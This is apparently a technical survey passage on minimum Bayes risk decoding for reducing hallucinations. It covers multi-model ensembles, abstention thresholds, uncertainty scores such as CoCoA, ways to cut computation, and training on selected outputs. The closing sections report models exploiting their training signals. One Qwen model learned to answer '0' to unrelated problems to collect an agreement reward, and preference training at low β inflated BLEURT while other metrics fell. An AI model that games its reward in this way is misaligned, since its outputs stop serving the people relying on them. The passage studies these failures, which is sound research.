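The calculation also assumes that different models err independently. Fang and colleagues make an even stronger assumption in arguing that MBR decoding selects correct answers, namely that two hallucinated outputs resemble each other no more than either resembles a correct output. This sets b equal to c in the two-group condition, so supported outputs win whatever their share. The argument therefore doesn't cover hallucinated outputs that closely resemble each other, which is the case where the method is most likely to fail.

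*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same effective-size formula to language models that judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were between 91% and 93% accurate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Correlations could be lower for open-ended questions, because these judges had only two options and any two that were wrong gave the same answer.

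A correlation between models is easy to add to the formula. If errors from different models have a correlation of r, each sample is correlated with M − 1 samples from its own model and (K − 1)M samples from the others:

N_eff = KM / [1 + (M − 1)ρ + (K − 1)Mr]

If four models each produce four samples, with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the 16 samples are worth 3.3 independent samples. This value of r is close to the figure for the open-weight judges. Adding more models raises N_eff, but never above 1/r, which is 5 here.

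Even a low average correlation can conceal a serious risk. Suppose all four models hold the same false belief on 1% of questions and err independently on the rest. On that 1%, all 16 samples agree on the false answer, so the system fails at any threshold. The overall failure probability is

P_fail = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (failure probability on the other questions)

If all the models share a false belief on 1% of questions, the system's error rate cannot fall below 1%, or 100 times the target of 10⁻⁴, however many samples it draws. With an average error rate of 10% per model, these shared beliefs produce a correlation of only about 0.09 between the models' errors, less than half of what Hossain and colleagues measured for the open-weight judges. The system can reach the target only if all the models share a false belief on fewer than one question in 10,000.

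A rate near 1% is plausible for difficult questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, or about 1.3%. Across those 160 questions, the share of models choosing the most common wrong answer was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, which suggests that at least 70% of the models agreed on a wrong answer for about 60 questions, or 0.5% of the test. Newer models would probably miss fewer of these questions. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were wrong on 5 of the 305 questions, or 1.6%, though at least one of the five depended on a document the models did not have.

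Longer answers are more likely to contain a shared error because they make more claims. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of containing an error that all the models share, 26% of answers with 30 claims will contain at least one error that checking for agreement cannot detect.

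## Drawing on several models and withholding an answer

An error that one model repeats in every sample may not occur in another model's outputs. Pooling samples from several models can therefore help the system reject some errors that more samples from one model would only reinforce. If no output agrees well enough with the rest, the system can return nothing and leave the question to a person.

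### Averaging over several sets of weights

The models in a pool don't have to come from different companies. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities, but limited training data leave many different settings about equally plausible. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, average over several settings instead of relying on one. They replace a single model's probability for an output r with

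P(r | x) = average over weights θ of P(r | x, θ)

where more plausible weights count for more. MBR decoding then works as before. A false claim that results from the accidents of one training run should lose probability in the average.

Nobody can average over all possible weights, so Daheim and colleagues used four sets, which they obtained in two ways. The first was a training algorithm called IVON, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight, so they could draw all four sets from a single training run with almost no extra computation. The second was a deep ensemble of four models trained separately, with different random starting points and data orders, which takes four times as long to train.

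There are also two ways to combine the outputs:

- Joint scoring puts all the outputs in one pool and compares each with every other. With K models and M outputs from each, it takes (KM)² comparisons.
- Separate scoring compares each output only with outputs from the same model, then adds up the scores of any text that several models produced. It takes K × M² comparisons.

With four models and ten outputs from each, joint scoring takes 1,600 comparisons and separate scoring 400.

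The choice between separate and joint scoring matters when one model is consistently wrong. Suppose one of four models repeats a false date in nearly identical sentences, whose average utility against one another is 0.95. The other three give the true date in more varied wording, with an average utility of 0.7 against one another, and the utility between a true and a false output is 0.4. Separate scoring selects the false date, by 0.95 to 0.7, because it compares each output only with others from the same model. Joint scoring compares outputs across all four models and selects the true date, by 0.63 to 0.54. Separate scoring takes less computation, but it gives up much of the benefit of having several models unless they produce identical texts.

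Daheim and colleagues also tried averaging the models' probabilities for each token during generation. This needs no more comparisons than using a single model, but the system has to run all the models in step and have access to their token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It can also mix claims from different models. Suppose one model always generates the claim that a person was born in Bern in 1970, and another always generates Basel in 1980. Averaging over whole outputs gives each answer half the probability. Averaging token by token can also produce "Bern in 1980", which neither model would generate alone, if each model predicts its own year regardless of the city before it.

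### Effects on hallucination measures

Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and measured hallucinated content automatically. They used FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a summary is consistent with its article, and LaBSE, which measures how similar a translation is to its source. Higher scores are better on both.

| System | FactCC, XSum | LaBSE, English–German | LaBSE, Turkish–English |
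|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 27.50 | 83.47 | 76.02 |
| One model, IVON | 23.56 | 83.51 | 77.12 |
| Four sets from one run, joint | 26.07 | 84.01 | 77.79 |
| Four training runs, joint | 27.40 | 84.20 | 77.60 |
| Four sets from one run, separate | 27.50 | 83.96 | 77.35 |
| Four training runs, separate | 32.86 | 84.04 | 77.56 |

In summarization, only one of the four combinations beat ordinary MBR decoding with an ordinarily trained model, while one tied with it and two scored lower. All four beat the single IVON model, but that model scored almost four points below that baseline, so much of their gain only made up for the loss from IVON training.

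The best score, 32.86, came from separate scoring, which had a larger pool of candidates. Daheim and colleagues gave every system 400 comparisons per article, which allowed 40 outputs for separate scoring but only 20 for a single model or joint scoring. The best score also comes from one ensemble, while the single-model scores are averages over four training runs. The improvement may be real, but it needs confirmation on more datasets.

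The LaBSE gains in translation were more consistent but small. The best combination beat the single IVON model by 0.7 points in both language pairs. For models trained from scratch on two other translation datasets, the best gains ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 points. In some of those comparisons, the ensemble also had a larger budget than the single model.

An average LaBSE score can't show how many hallucinations disappeared. If 1% of translations were unrelated to the source and scored 20, and an ensemble raised their scores to 85, the average would rise by 0.65 points. The average would rise just as much if every translation's score improved by 0.65 points. Daheim and colleagues didn't count hallucinated translations, so either explanation could be right.

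They also combined ready-made models from different developers, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, without any training. On translation between German and English, individual models averaged 24.59 BLEU with ten outputs each. With three models, joint scoring reached 29.12 and separate scoring reached 26.50. Comparing outputs across models evidently helped, as the example of the false date suggests. But the combined pool held 30 outputs rather than ten, and the baseline was the average model rather than the best one. BLEU also measures overall quality rather than hallucination.

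Across the translation experiments, ensembles did better when their members' outputs differed more. When Daheim and colleagues trained models from scratch, sampling weights from a single run often produced models too similar to help, and combining models from separate runs worked better.

### HUMBR on public benchmarks

HUMBR, Meta's system for regulatory text, uses models from different companies. For public tests, Fang and colleagues drew four outputs from Llama-3.3-70B and four from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then chose among the eight using the hybrid of embedding similarity and word overlap described earlier.

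Fang and colleagues compared HUMBR with greedy decoding and with universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads the candidates and chooses the one most consistent with the rest. They used two benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer was both true and informative. From LegalBench, they took five tasks that classify contract clauses and two that apply legal rules.

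| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LegalBench, clause accuracy | LegalBench, rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Universal self-consistency | 76.5% | 39.2% | 45.5% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| Oracle | 81.5% | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because different models might share the same misconceptions. HUMBR led universal self-consistency by about 31 questions. The judge agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 sampled questions, and many of its errors probably affect both methods equally.

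Fang and colleagues conclude from the small gap to the oracle that HUMBR's selection is nearly optimal. On TruthfulQA, however, the oracle chose the candidate whose characters best matched the reference answer, so it could pick a false answer that resembled the reference over a true one worded differently. An oracle that chose any answer the judge accepted might score well above 81.5%, so the gap understates the room for improvement.

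The design doesn't fully separate the benefits of mixing models from those of the selection rule. Universal self-consistency and HUMBR both choose from a pool, so the 3.8 points between them on TruthfulQA are reasonable evidence for HUMBR's rule. The other 7 points of its lead over greedy decoding could come from adding a better model, sampling more than once, or choosing by consensus. Running MBR decoding on eight outputs from each model alone and choosing at random from the mixed pool would help distinguish these explanations. Fang and colleagues report neither test, and they don't identify the model behind the greedy baseline.

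The 15-point lead on contract clauses is harder to explain. Fang and colleagues attribute it to HUMBR's ability to weigh the reasoning in each output, but for one of these tasks they prompt the model for a single word: entailment, contradiction or not mentioned. With one-word answers, HUMBR's rule is close to a majority vote, and a language model asked to find the majority among eight words should usually choose the same answer.

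Ties may be part of the explanation. If all four Llama outputs are "entailment" and all four Gemini outputs are "contradiction", the two answers have equal scores, and the winner depends on how the program breaks ties. Many programs return the first item in the list, so HUMBR could follow the same model whenever the two disagree. This would raise its accuracy if that model were the better one. Results for each model alone would show whether ties had this effect.

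### Drafting interpretations of regulations at Meta

Fang and colleagues also tested HUMBR on its intended task, drafting interpretations of regulatory passages for engineers. A legal expert then checks and edits each draft. The system's 16 outputs come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Two legal experts compared HUMBR's drafts with interpretations that lawyers had written without AI suggestions, and didn't know which was which. They preferred HUMBR's draft in 30 cases and the lawyers' in 7, a win rate with a 95% Wilson interval of about 66% to 90%. Against universal self-consistency, HUMBR won 17 times and lost twice. The counts include only cases the experts agreed on after discussion. The excluded cases were probably closer, so the true margin may be smaller.

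The experts also classified the faults in each set of drafts.

| Result | Human drafts | HUMBR drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |
| Too long | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Adds complexity | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Other, including restating the source | 8.3% | 11.0% |

HUMBR's drafts contradicted the regulation about half as often as the lawyers' drafts did, but they contained uncited references twice as often. Fang and colleagues explain that many of these were numbers the model had calculated from the text. They acknowledge that such additions are technically extrinsic hallucinations but consider them less serious than omissions. Contradictions and uncited references together affected 27.7% of HUMBR's drafts and 17.1% of the human ones, so whether HUMBR hallucinated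 less than the lawyers depends on whether correct numbers that the text doesn't state count as hallucinations.

The test exaggerated the lawyers' omissions because reviewers saw only isolated passages. Lawyers usually define a term once for a whole document, so a definition that appeared elsewhere looked like missing content. HUMBR repeats the definition wherever it is needed. If we leave out every draft marked for an omission, the share without faults is 39% for the lawyers and 45% for HUMBR, a gap of 6 points instead of 16.5. If all the drafts marked for omissions were sound, the lawyers' share would be 56%, higher than HUMBR's.

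The trial also can't show whether MBR decoding reduced hallucination, because Fang and colleagues report no hallucination rate for a single model on these regulations. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone might have contradicted the source in 2.5% of drafts, or in more or fewer. The human comparison can help a company decide whether to adopt the system, but it can't isolate the effect of choosing by agreement.

Meta can also use the agreement scores to monitor its models. Fang and colleagues propose retraining a model that often disagrees with the consensus, or giving it less weight. Either step would penalize a model that is right when the others share an error, as the strongest model in the Colombian law test sometimes was.

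### When to withhold an answer

With abstention, MBR decoding still selects the candidate with the highest average utility, but the system returns it only if that average reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and should also lower the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a system receives 100 questions. Agreement is above the threshold on 60 of them, and 6 of those answers are wrong. It is below the threshold on the other 40, and 16 of those answers are wrong. Answering everything gives an error rate of 22%. Abstaining on the 40 lowers the error rate to 10% but also withholds 24 correct answers. If agreement were unrelated to correctness, the threshold would reduce coverage and leave the error rate unchanged.

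HUMBR's published results don't show how well this trade-off works. Fang and colleagues set the threshold to zero for the public benchmarks so that every method answered every question. They don't report how often the deployed system abstained or how accurate its withheld drafts were.

Tomov and colleagues prove that if a question has exactly one correct answer, low agreement among a model's outputs guarantees a minimum average error. The correct answer is one of the possible answers, so its average distance from the outputs must be at least as large as the smallest average distance for any possible answer. With exact matching, if the most common answer has 40% of the model's probability, the correct one can have no more than 40%, so at least 60% of outputs must be wrong.

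The guarantee does not cover high agreement, since all the outputs could repeat the same falsehood. It also applies to the outputs as a group, so the selected answer may still be correct, because the correct answer could be the one with 40%. The proof also requires a search over all possible answers. Tomov and colleagues can do this for structures such as sets and labels, but ordinary MBR decoding searches only the pool.

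HUMBR's production threshold of 0.8 is stricter for tasks where accurate outputs vary more in wording. With the production weights, the correct paraphrase in the earlier clinic example has a utility of only 0.69. The system would abstain on a pool of accurate outputs that differed this much in wording, but it would accept near-copies with a wrong number. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using examples from their own task.

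Systems can also reduce risk by making vaguer statements instead of abstaining. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) tested rules designed for the worst case on tutoring and peer review, and found that they could lower quality by favoring generic text.

### How sampling affects the agreement score

Abstention works only if less accurate outputs tend to have lower agreement scores. Daheim and colleagues tested this on German–English translation by discarding more and more of the lowest-scoring translations and checking whether the quality of the rest rose.

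With random sampling, the score ranked translations well, even when all the outputs came from one model. Ensembles did better still. With beam search and a single model, the score failed completely. This is probably because beam search returns similar texts whether or not the model is confident, so high agreement partly reflects the search method. Scoring separately with several models made beam search much more reliable, particularly when the models came from different training runs.

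Beam search can work well for short answers if the system accounts for their probabilities. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, illustrate this with a question about who sang "Thriller". Two of five random samples name Michael Jackson, which gives an agreement of 0.4. A beam search list instead contains five different texts with their probabilities. "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" have a combined probability of 0.58, which estimates the model's confidence more precisely than two votes out of five.

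Fadeeva and colleagues compared ten beam search outputs, weighted by probability, with ten random samples on six sets of short-answer questions. They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on the average quality of the answers that remain as the most uncertain ones are rejected first. The ratio is 0 if the order of rejection is no better than random and 1 if the worst answers are always rejected first. For basic agreement, beam search raised the ratio on all six models, for example from 0.505 to 0.543 on the base version of Llama 3.1.

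The advantage faded for answers of about seven tokens or more. Random samples of very short answers contain many duplicates (30% to 50% in one test), but fewer as answers get longer. A short list from beam search also covers less of the total probability when answers are long. Daheim and colleagues tested whole sentences and gave every beam search output equal weight, so the two results don't conflict.

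Fadeeva and colleagues also state that ten beam search outputs are certain to give a lower error than ten random samples if they cover more than 84% of the probability, but this isn't always true. If the list covers 85% and all its outputs agree with the answer, while all the outputs in the remaining 15% disagree, the list's estimate of disagreement is off by 0.15. The standard error of ten random samples is 0.11. The rule is still a useful guide, and about 23% of the trivia questions in one test met its condition.

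Better sampling doesn't help when the model gives a wrong answer high probability. In another of their examples, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Melbourne", the correct answer, 0.07. Random sampling and beam search both yield high confidence, so any reasonable threshold would accept the false answer. Ding's tests of GPT-4.1 suggest that such confident errors can be common on hard questions.

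### Combining agreement with the model's confidence

A model's probability for an answer offers a second signal. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply it by disagreement to get an uncertainty score:

U(h) = u(h) × average over samples r of [1 − s(h, r)]

Here s(h, r) is the similarity between the answer h and a sample r, and u(h) is the model's uncertainty about h, for example the negative logarithm of its probability. If two answers both have an average dissimilarity of 0.3 from the samples, but the model gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.05, their scores are 0.15 and 0.90. If a system had to withhold one of them, it would withhold the less probable answer.

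Vashurin and colleagues tested the score on answers from greedy decoding. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The version of CoCoA in the table uses the probability of the whole answer.

| Model and task | Agreement alone | Probability alone | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, questions | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1, translation | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.519 |
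| Llama 3.1, summaries | 0.024 | 0.328 | 0.378 |
| Mistral, questions | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.509 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.497 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.051 | 0.287 | 0.330 |
| Falcon 3, questions | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| Falcon 3, translation | 0.416 | 0.356 | 0.505 |
| Falcon 3, summaries | 0.226 | 0.201 | 0.257 |

CoCoA beat both of its components in all nine cases, with the largest gains in translation. Abstaining on agreement alone looks risky for summarization, because with Llama and Mistral, agreement ranked XSum summaries by factual consistency hardly better than chance. Two faithful summaries can emphasize different parts of an article, so low agreement need not mean that either is wrong. But these tests compare summaries of different articles, so agreement could still help to choose among summaries of the same one.

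The two studies differ on which agreement score to use. Daheim and colleagues got slightly better results by averaging the utilities of all pairs of outputs than by using the selected output's score. Vashurin and colleagues found that averaging over all pairs worked worse than measuring how far the answer was from the samples. The difference may come from the answers they scored. MBR decoding chooses an output that is typical of the pool, so its score and the pool's average carry similar information. A greedy answer may be unlike the samples, and the average over all pairs doesn't measure that.

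Multiplying the two signals can miss errors that the samples share. If every sample means the same as the answer, the dissimilarity is zero, so the uncertainty is also zero, however low a probability the model assigns to the wording. Adding the signals would still give an improbable answer some uncertainty, but it performed worse overall in tests by Vashurin and colleagues.

CoCoA also needs several extra samples per question and access to token probabilities. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it may require too much computation where users need fast replies. Vashurin and colleagues offer a version in which a small network is trained to predict disagreement from the model's internal state, without drawing samples. For Llama 3.1, this lowered the ratio only from 0.451 to 0.449 on questions and from 0.378 to 0.358 on summaries.

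The best score may depend on the form of the answer. Tomov and colleagues compared CoCoA and several other measures with the average distance between their constructed answer and the samples. That distance ranked answers best for four of five kinds of output, including sets of answers and summaries converted into relations. For questions with a single answer, it did about as well as existing methods.

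Disagreement between models can reveal some errors that can't be detected from one model's probabilities or the agreement among its answers. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes adding a term equal to the average similarity among one model's answers minus their average similarity to the answers of other models of about the same size. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the term is 0.55 and the system has a reason to abstain. If all the models repeat the same false answer, the term is close to zero and doesn't reveal the error.

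## Reducing the cost and training on selected outputs

A larger pool gives a more precise estimate of expected utility, but the number of comparisons grows much faster than the pool. Engineers can approximate some of the comparisons, or use MBR decoding only to prepare training data. The model trained on that data then needs to generate only one output per input.

### Counting the work

*Quit While You're Ahead* points out that scoring N outputs takes N² utility calls when the same outputs serve as candidates and pseudo-references. Going from 16 outputs to 256 therefore requires 16 times as many generations and 256 times as many utility calls.

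Comparison time depends on the utility function. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) reports 0.4 seconds for about a million chrF comparisons. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.65 minutes on one Google TPU chip to compare 256 translations using BLEURT. The table applies these rates to both pool sizes and assumes half a second per call for a language-model judge. The hardware differed, so the times are comparable only in rough scale.

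| | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 16 | 256 |
| Utility calls | 256 | 65,536 |
| Time with chrF | under 1 millisecond | 0.03 seconds |
| Time with BLEURT | 1.8 seconds | 7.65 minutes |
| Time with a judge | 2 minutes | 9 hours |

Generating the outputs takes most of the time when they are compared by word or character overlap, but the comparisons take most of it when a judge makes them. A source-based metric scores each candidate once, so 256 candidates need only 256 calls. Finkelstein and colleagues found this 109 times faster than MBR scoring, even on an older chip.

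Much of the work can run in parallel because the N generations don't depend on one another, and neither do the utility calls. The model still has to generate each output one token at a time. Using more chips reduces the waiting time but not the total computation. Daheim and colleagues note that when several models contribute outputs, scoring each model's outputs separately also lets each model's comparisons run independently.

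### Dropping weak candidates early

Most candidates are clearly worse than the leader after a few comparisons. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, stop scoring them at that point:

1. Score up to 256 candidates against a few pseudo-references (8 with COMET, 16 with chrF++), and find the leader.
2. Draw 500 new sets of the same size from those pseudo-references, with repeats allowed, and recompute the averages from the scores already known.
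3. Drop every candidate that matches or beats the leader in no more than 1% of the sets.
4. Double the number of pseudo-references and repeat until one candidate remains or the number reaches 256.

Pruning cut the average number of utility calls from 65,082 to 3,831 on German–English translation with COMET, and the COMET score stayed at 78.37. The pruning method chose the same translation as standard MBR decoding for 85% of sentences. For the others, bilingual readers preferred the standard method's choice 48 times and the pruning method's choice 42 times, with 35 ties.

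The saving in time was smaller. For 100 sentences, computing the utilities took 13 seconds instead of 193, but the total fell only from 398 seconds to 211 because the system still had to generate the outputs and compute their embeddings. Beam search took 27 seconds. Pruning also splits the work into successive rounds with smaller batches, which use the hardware less efficiently.

Pruning rarely discards a correct answer that full scoring would have chosen. Suppose 40% of outputs contain the same false date, the rest contain the true one, and the utility function is exact match. With eight pseudo-references, the first round can drop the true date only if at least seven of them contain the false one, which happens less than 1% of the time.

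The pruning settings matter less than the number of comparisons. Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested pruning on SAMSum, a collection of chat summaries, with 64 samples. The summaries' InfoLM score (lower is better) was between about 1.96 and 1.98 with 1/32 of the comparisons, depending on the settings, and about 1.79 or 1.80 with half of the comparisons.

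### Averaging the pseudo-references

Vamvas and Sennrich convert each pseudo-reference into the form the metric uses, such as character-sequence counts for chrF or a vector for COMET, and average the results. They then compare each candidate with this average instead of with every pseudo-reference. If 70 of 100 pseudo-references contain "40" and 30 contain "90", the averaged counts still give "40" more weight.

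The shortcut is exact when the utility function is an inner product, as with the cosine similarity discussed earlier. COMET passes its vectors through another network, so for COMET the shortcut is approximate. The table shows averages over four translation directions, with 1,024 samples and COMET as the utility function. BLEURT measures the quality of the selected translations, and the times are per sentence.

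| Method | BLEURT | Scoring time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 73.17 | – | 0.2 s |
| MBR, all comparisons | 74.93 | 23.1 s | 27.9 s |
| MBR, averaged reference | 74.67 | 1.1 s | 5.9 s |
| Averaged reference, then full scoring of the best 20 | 74.87 | 1.5 s | 6.3 s |

Averaging kept most of the improvement over beam search. Generating the samples then took most of the remaining time, so even faster scoring would help little. The method doesn't work with utility functions that process the candidate and pseudo-reference together, such as BLEURT or a language-model judge, although the time saved would be greatest for these.

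For structured answers, the task-aware method of Tomov and colleagues often avoids pairwise comparisons, so computation grows only linearly with the number of samples.

### Filling in a partly computed matrix

Trabelsi and colleagues compute only some entries of the utility matrix and estimate the rest. This works because a candidate that scores well against one pseudo-reference usually scores well against others, which makes the entries highly predictable. Suppose candidate A scores 0.8 against one pseudo-reference and 0.6 against a second, while candidate B scores 0.4 against the first. If the rows are proportional, B should score 0.3 against the second. Real matrices came close to this pattern. Their second component was, on average, less than 5% as large as the first.

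The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the utilities of a random subset of pairs, such as one in 16.
2. Give every candidate and pseudo-reference a short list of numbers. The estimated utility of a pair is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.
3. Adjust the candidates' numbers to fit the known utilities, then the pseudo-references' numbers, and repeat. This is called alternating least squares.
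4. Fill in the missing entries and return the candidate with the highest average.

With 128 English–German translations per input, computing one in 16 entries of the utility matrix reduced the utility calls from 16,384 to 1,024. The COMET score was 83.63, compared with 83.52 for the full matrix. Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that the method maintains translation quality.

Their human evaluation is less reassuring. Professional translators marked errors in 65 examples where four methods, using pools of 256 translations, had all chosen differently. Full MBR decoding averaged 1.169 error points, matrix completion 1.370, a smaller pool 1.566, and fewer pseudo-references 1.746. The sample is small and excludes cases where the methods agreed, so the typical loss is probably smaller. But the translators rated full MBR decoding best on these examples, while COMET scored it below two of the approximations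 on the whole test set. An unchanged COMET score is therefore weak evidence that an approximation does no harm.

Cheng and Vlachos, Vamvas and Sennrich, and Trabelsi and colleagues all approximated the scores, but none of them counted hallucinations afterwards. A translation detached from its source usually scores far below the others, so it should still be rejected. A wrong number is more likely to be selected because the difference in scores can be small. In the earlier example where 80% of outputs had the right number, those outputs scored only 0.03 higher, so a slightly larger error in the estimates could reverse the order.

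### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

Fine-tuning on selected outputs moves the compute-heavy comparisons from everyday use to training. Finkelstein and colleagues drew 256 translations per sentence with epsilon sampling, selected one with BLEURT as the utility function, and trained a translation model to reproduce the selected texts. These texts came either from the model itself or from a stronger "teacher", Google's PaLM-2 Bison. After training, the model used ordinary beam search.

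The table shows COMET scores for English–German translation. All the trained models started from the same base model.

| System | COMET |
|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 |
| Base model, MBR decoding | 59.35 |
| Trained on its own beam search outputs, 30,426 sentences | 57.08 |
| Trained on its own MBR outputs, 30,426 sentences | 58.02 |
| Trained on its own MBR outputs, 200,000 sentences | 59.94 |
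| Trained on human translations, 30,426 sentences | 60.95 |
| Trained on PaLM-2's MBR outputs, 200,000 sentences | 63.51 |

With enough training sentences, beam search from the model trained on selected outputs scored slightly higher than MBR decoding from the original model. Training the model on its own beam search outputs made it worse, so the benefit came from selection and not just from extra training. The largest improvement required outputs from a better model.

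Scoring the 200,000 sentences took 5.1 hours on 5,000 TPU chips. MBR decoding would need the same amount of scoring to translate 200,000 sentences for users, so training saves computation for any service that translates many more than that.

Nine professional translators confirmed that models improved when trained on outputs selected with a source-based metric. They didn't rate the models trained on MBR outputs, and nobody counted hallucinations.

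### Preference training on high- and low-scoring pairs

Fine-tuning uses only the winning output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also use the losers. Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of outputs and teaches the model to prefer one to the other. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, it computes the margin

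M = β × [log(P_new(w) / P_old(w)) − log(P_new(l) / P_old(l))]

and minimizes −log σ(M), where σ(M) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ). P_old and P_new are the probabilities before and after training, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its original behavior. At the start, M is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, then with β at 0.7 the margin is 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.32.

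Yang and colleagues drew 8 to 32 translations per sentence, ranked them by MBR score with BLEURT, and paired them, for example the best with the middle and the middle with the worst. On Chinese–English news, beam search with the multilingual model BLOOMZ-mt scored 60.3 on BLEURT. MBR decoding with 32 samples raised this to 63.4, and beam search after preference training on such pairs scored 63.9. COMET scores also rose.

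In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to general instructions, with the language-model judge Prometheus as the utility function. They drew 12 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs. They repeated this twice with new prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the models' answers to GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, after a correction for length.

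| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Before training, MBR decoding with 30 answers | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| After preference training, greedy decoding | 8.9% | 15.3% |

Preference training recovered most of the benefit of MBR decoding for the smaller model and exceeded it for the larger one. The smaller model reached only 6.5% after three rounds of fine-tuning on the winning answers alone. The gains were largest in open-ended writing and smaller in mathematics and coding. The benchmark measures overall quality, so these figures don't show whether the answers contained fewer false claims.

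### Training studies that measure hallucinated content

Some recent studies do measure hallucinated content after training, but they use a different training signal. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) label every answer as factual or not. They swap the preferred and rejected answers in a pair when the preferred one is less factual, and require a larger margin when only the preferred answer is factual. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. They also warn that ordinary preference training can reinforce hallucinations if the preferences reward fluency and confidence.

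This result shows that preference training can greatly reduce hallucinated content when the labels identify it. MBR scores don't label factuality, so training on them may not produce the same reduction. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses agreement among factuality metrics rather than among outputs. It discards pairs on which the metrics disagree strongly, and reports better factuality scores for both large and small models.

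Another approach is to train a smaller model on a teacher model's full token probabilities instead of one selected text. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) found that this method reduced hallucinated content in summaries in most comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. The exceptions included Llama 2 on XSum, which did slightly worse on one measure of factual accuracy.

### When the model learns from its own agreement

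Training a model on the outputs selected by MBR decoding makes a shared error more probable, whereas decoding alone leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example of a false date in 70% of samples, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the more common answer. After three rounds, the false date appears in 95% of samples. The chance that at least one of ten samples contains the true date falls from 97% to 41%, and the model is less likely to abstain because its samples agree more.

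Training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer can reinforce wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way on science questions learned to answer "0" to unrelated problems. On one problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as the final answer and received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

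*From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a mathematics competition and found that agreement among the model's answers rose much faster when it trained on majority-vote labels than on correct answers, but accuracy did not rise to match. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this process as a race between the leading answers, in which one can become locked in early.

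Majority-vote training sometimes works. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes models that improve at first and then collapse, along with a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verified answers as a reward, a question it describes as unsettled. The replacement can work because errors on individual questions need not ruin the combined update from a whole batch.

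These experiments mostly involve short answers and rewards that the system recalculates as the model changes. One round of fine-tuning on a fixed set of translations gives errors less opportunity to build up. Yang and colleagues warn that their method could amplify undesirable content if the utility function favors agreement among bad translations, but they infer this risk rather than measure it.

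Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence that training can exploit a metric's biases. When they lowered β from 0.7 to 0.1, the BLEURT score rose from 63.3 to 64.5, while COMET fell from 77.7 to 71.3 and BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9. They also noticed repetitive outputs at low β, which are a sign of oscillatory hallucinations, although they didn't count those. Finkelstein and colleagues found a related problem after fine-tuning a model on 30,426 sentences selected with BLEURT. Applying MBR decoding with BLEURT to the trained model lowered its COMET score from 58.02 to 55.21, while selecting outputs with a source-based metric raised it to 60.03.
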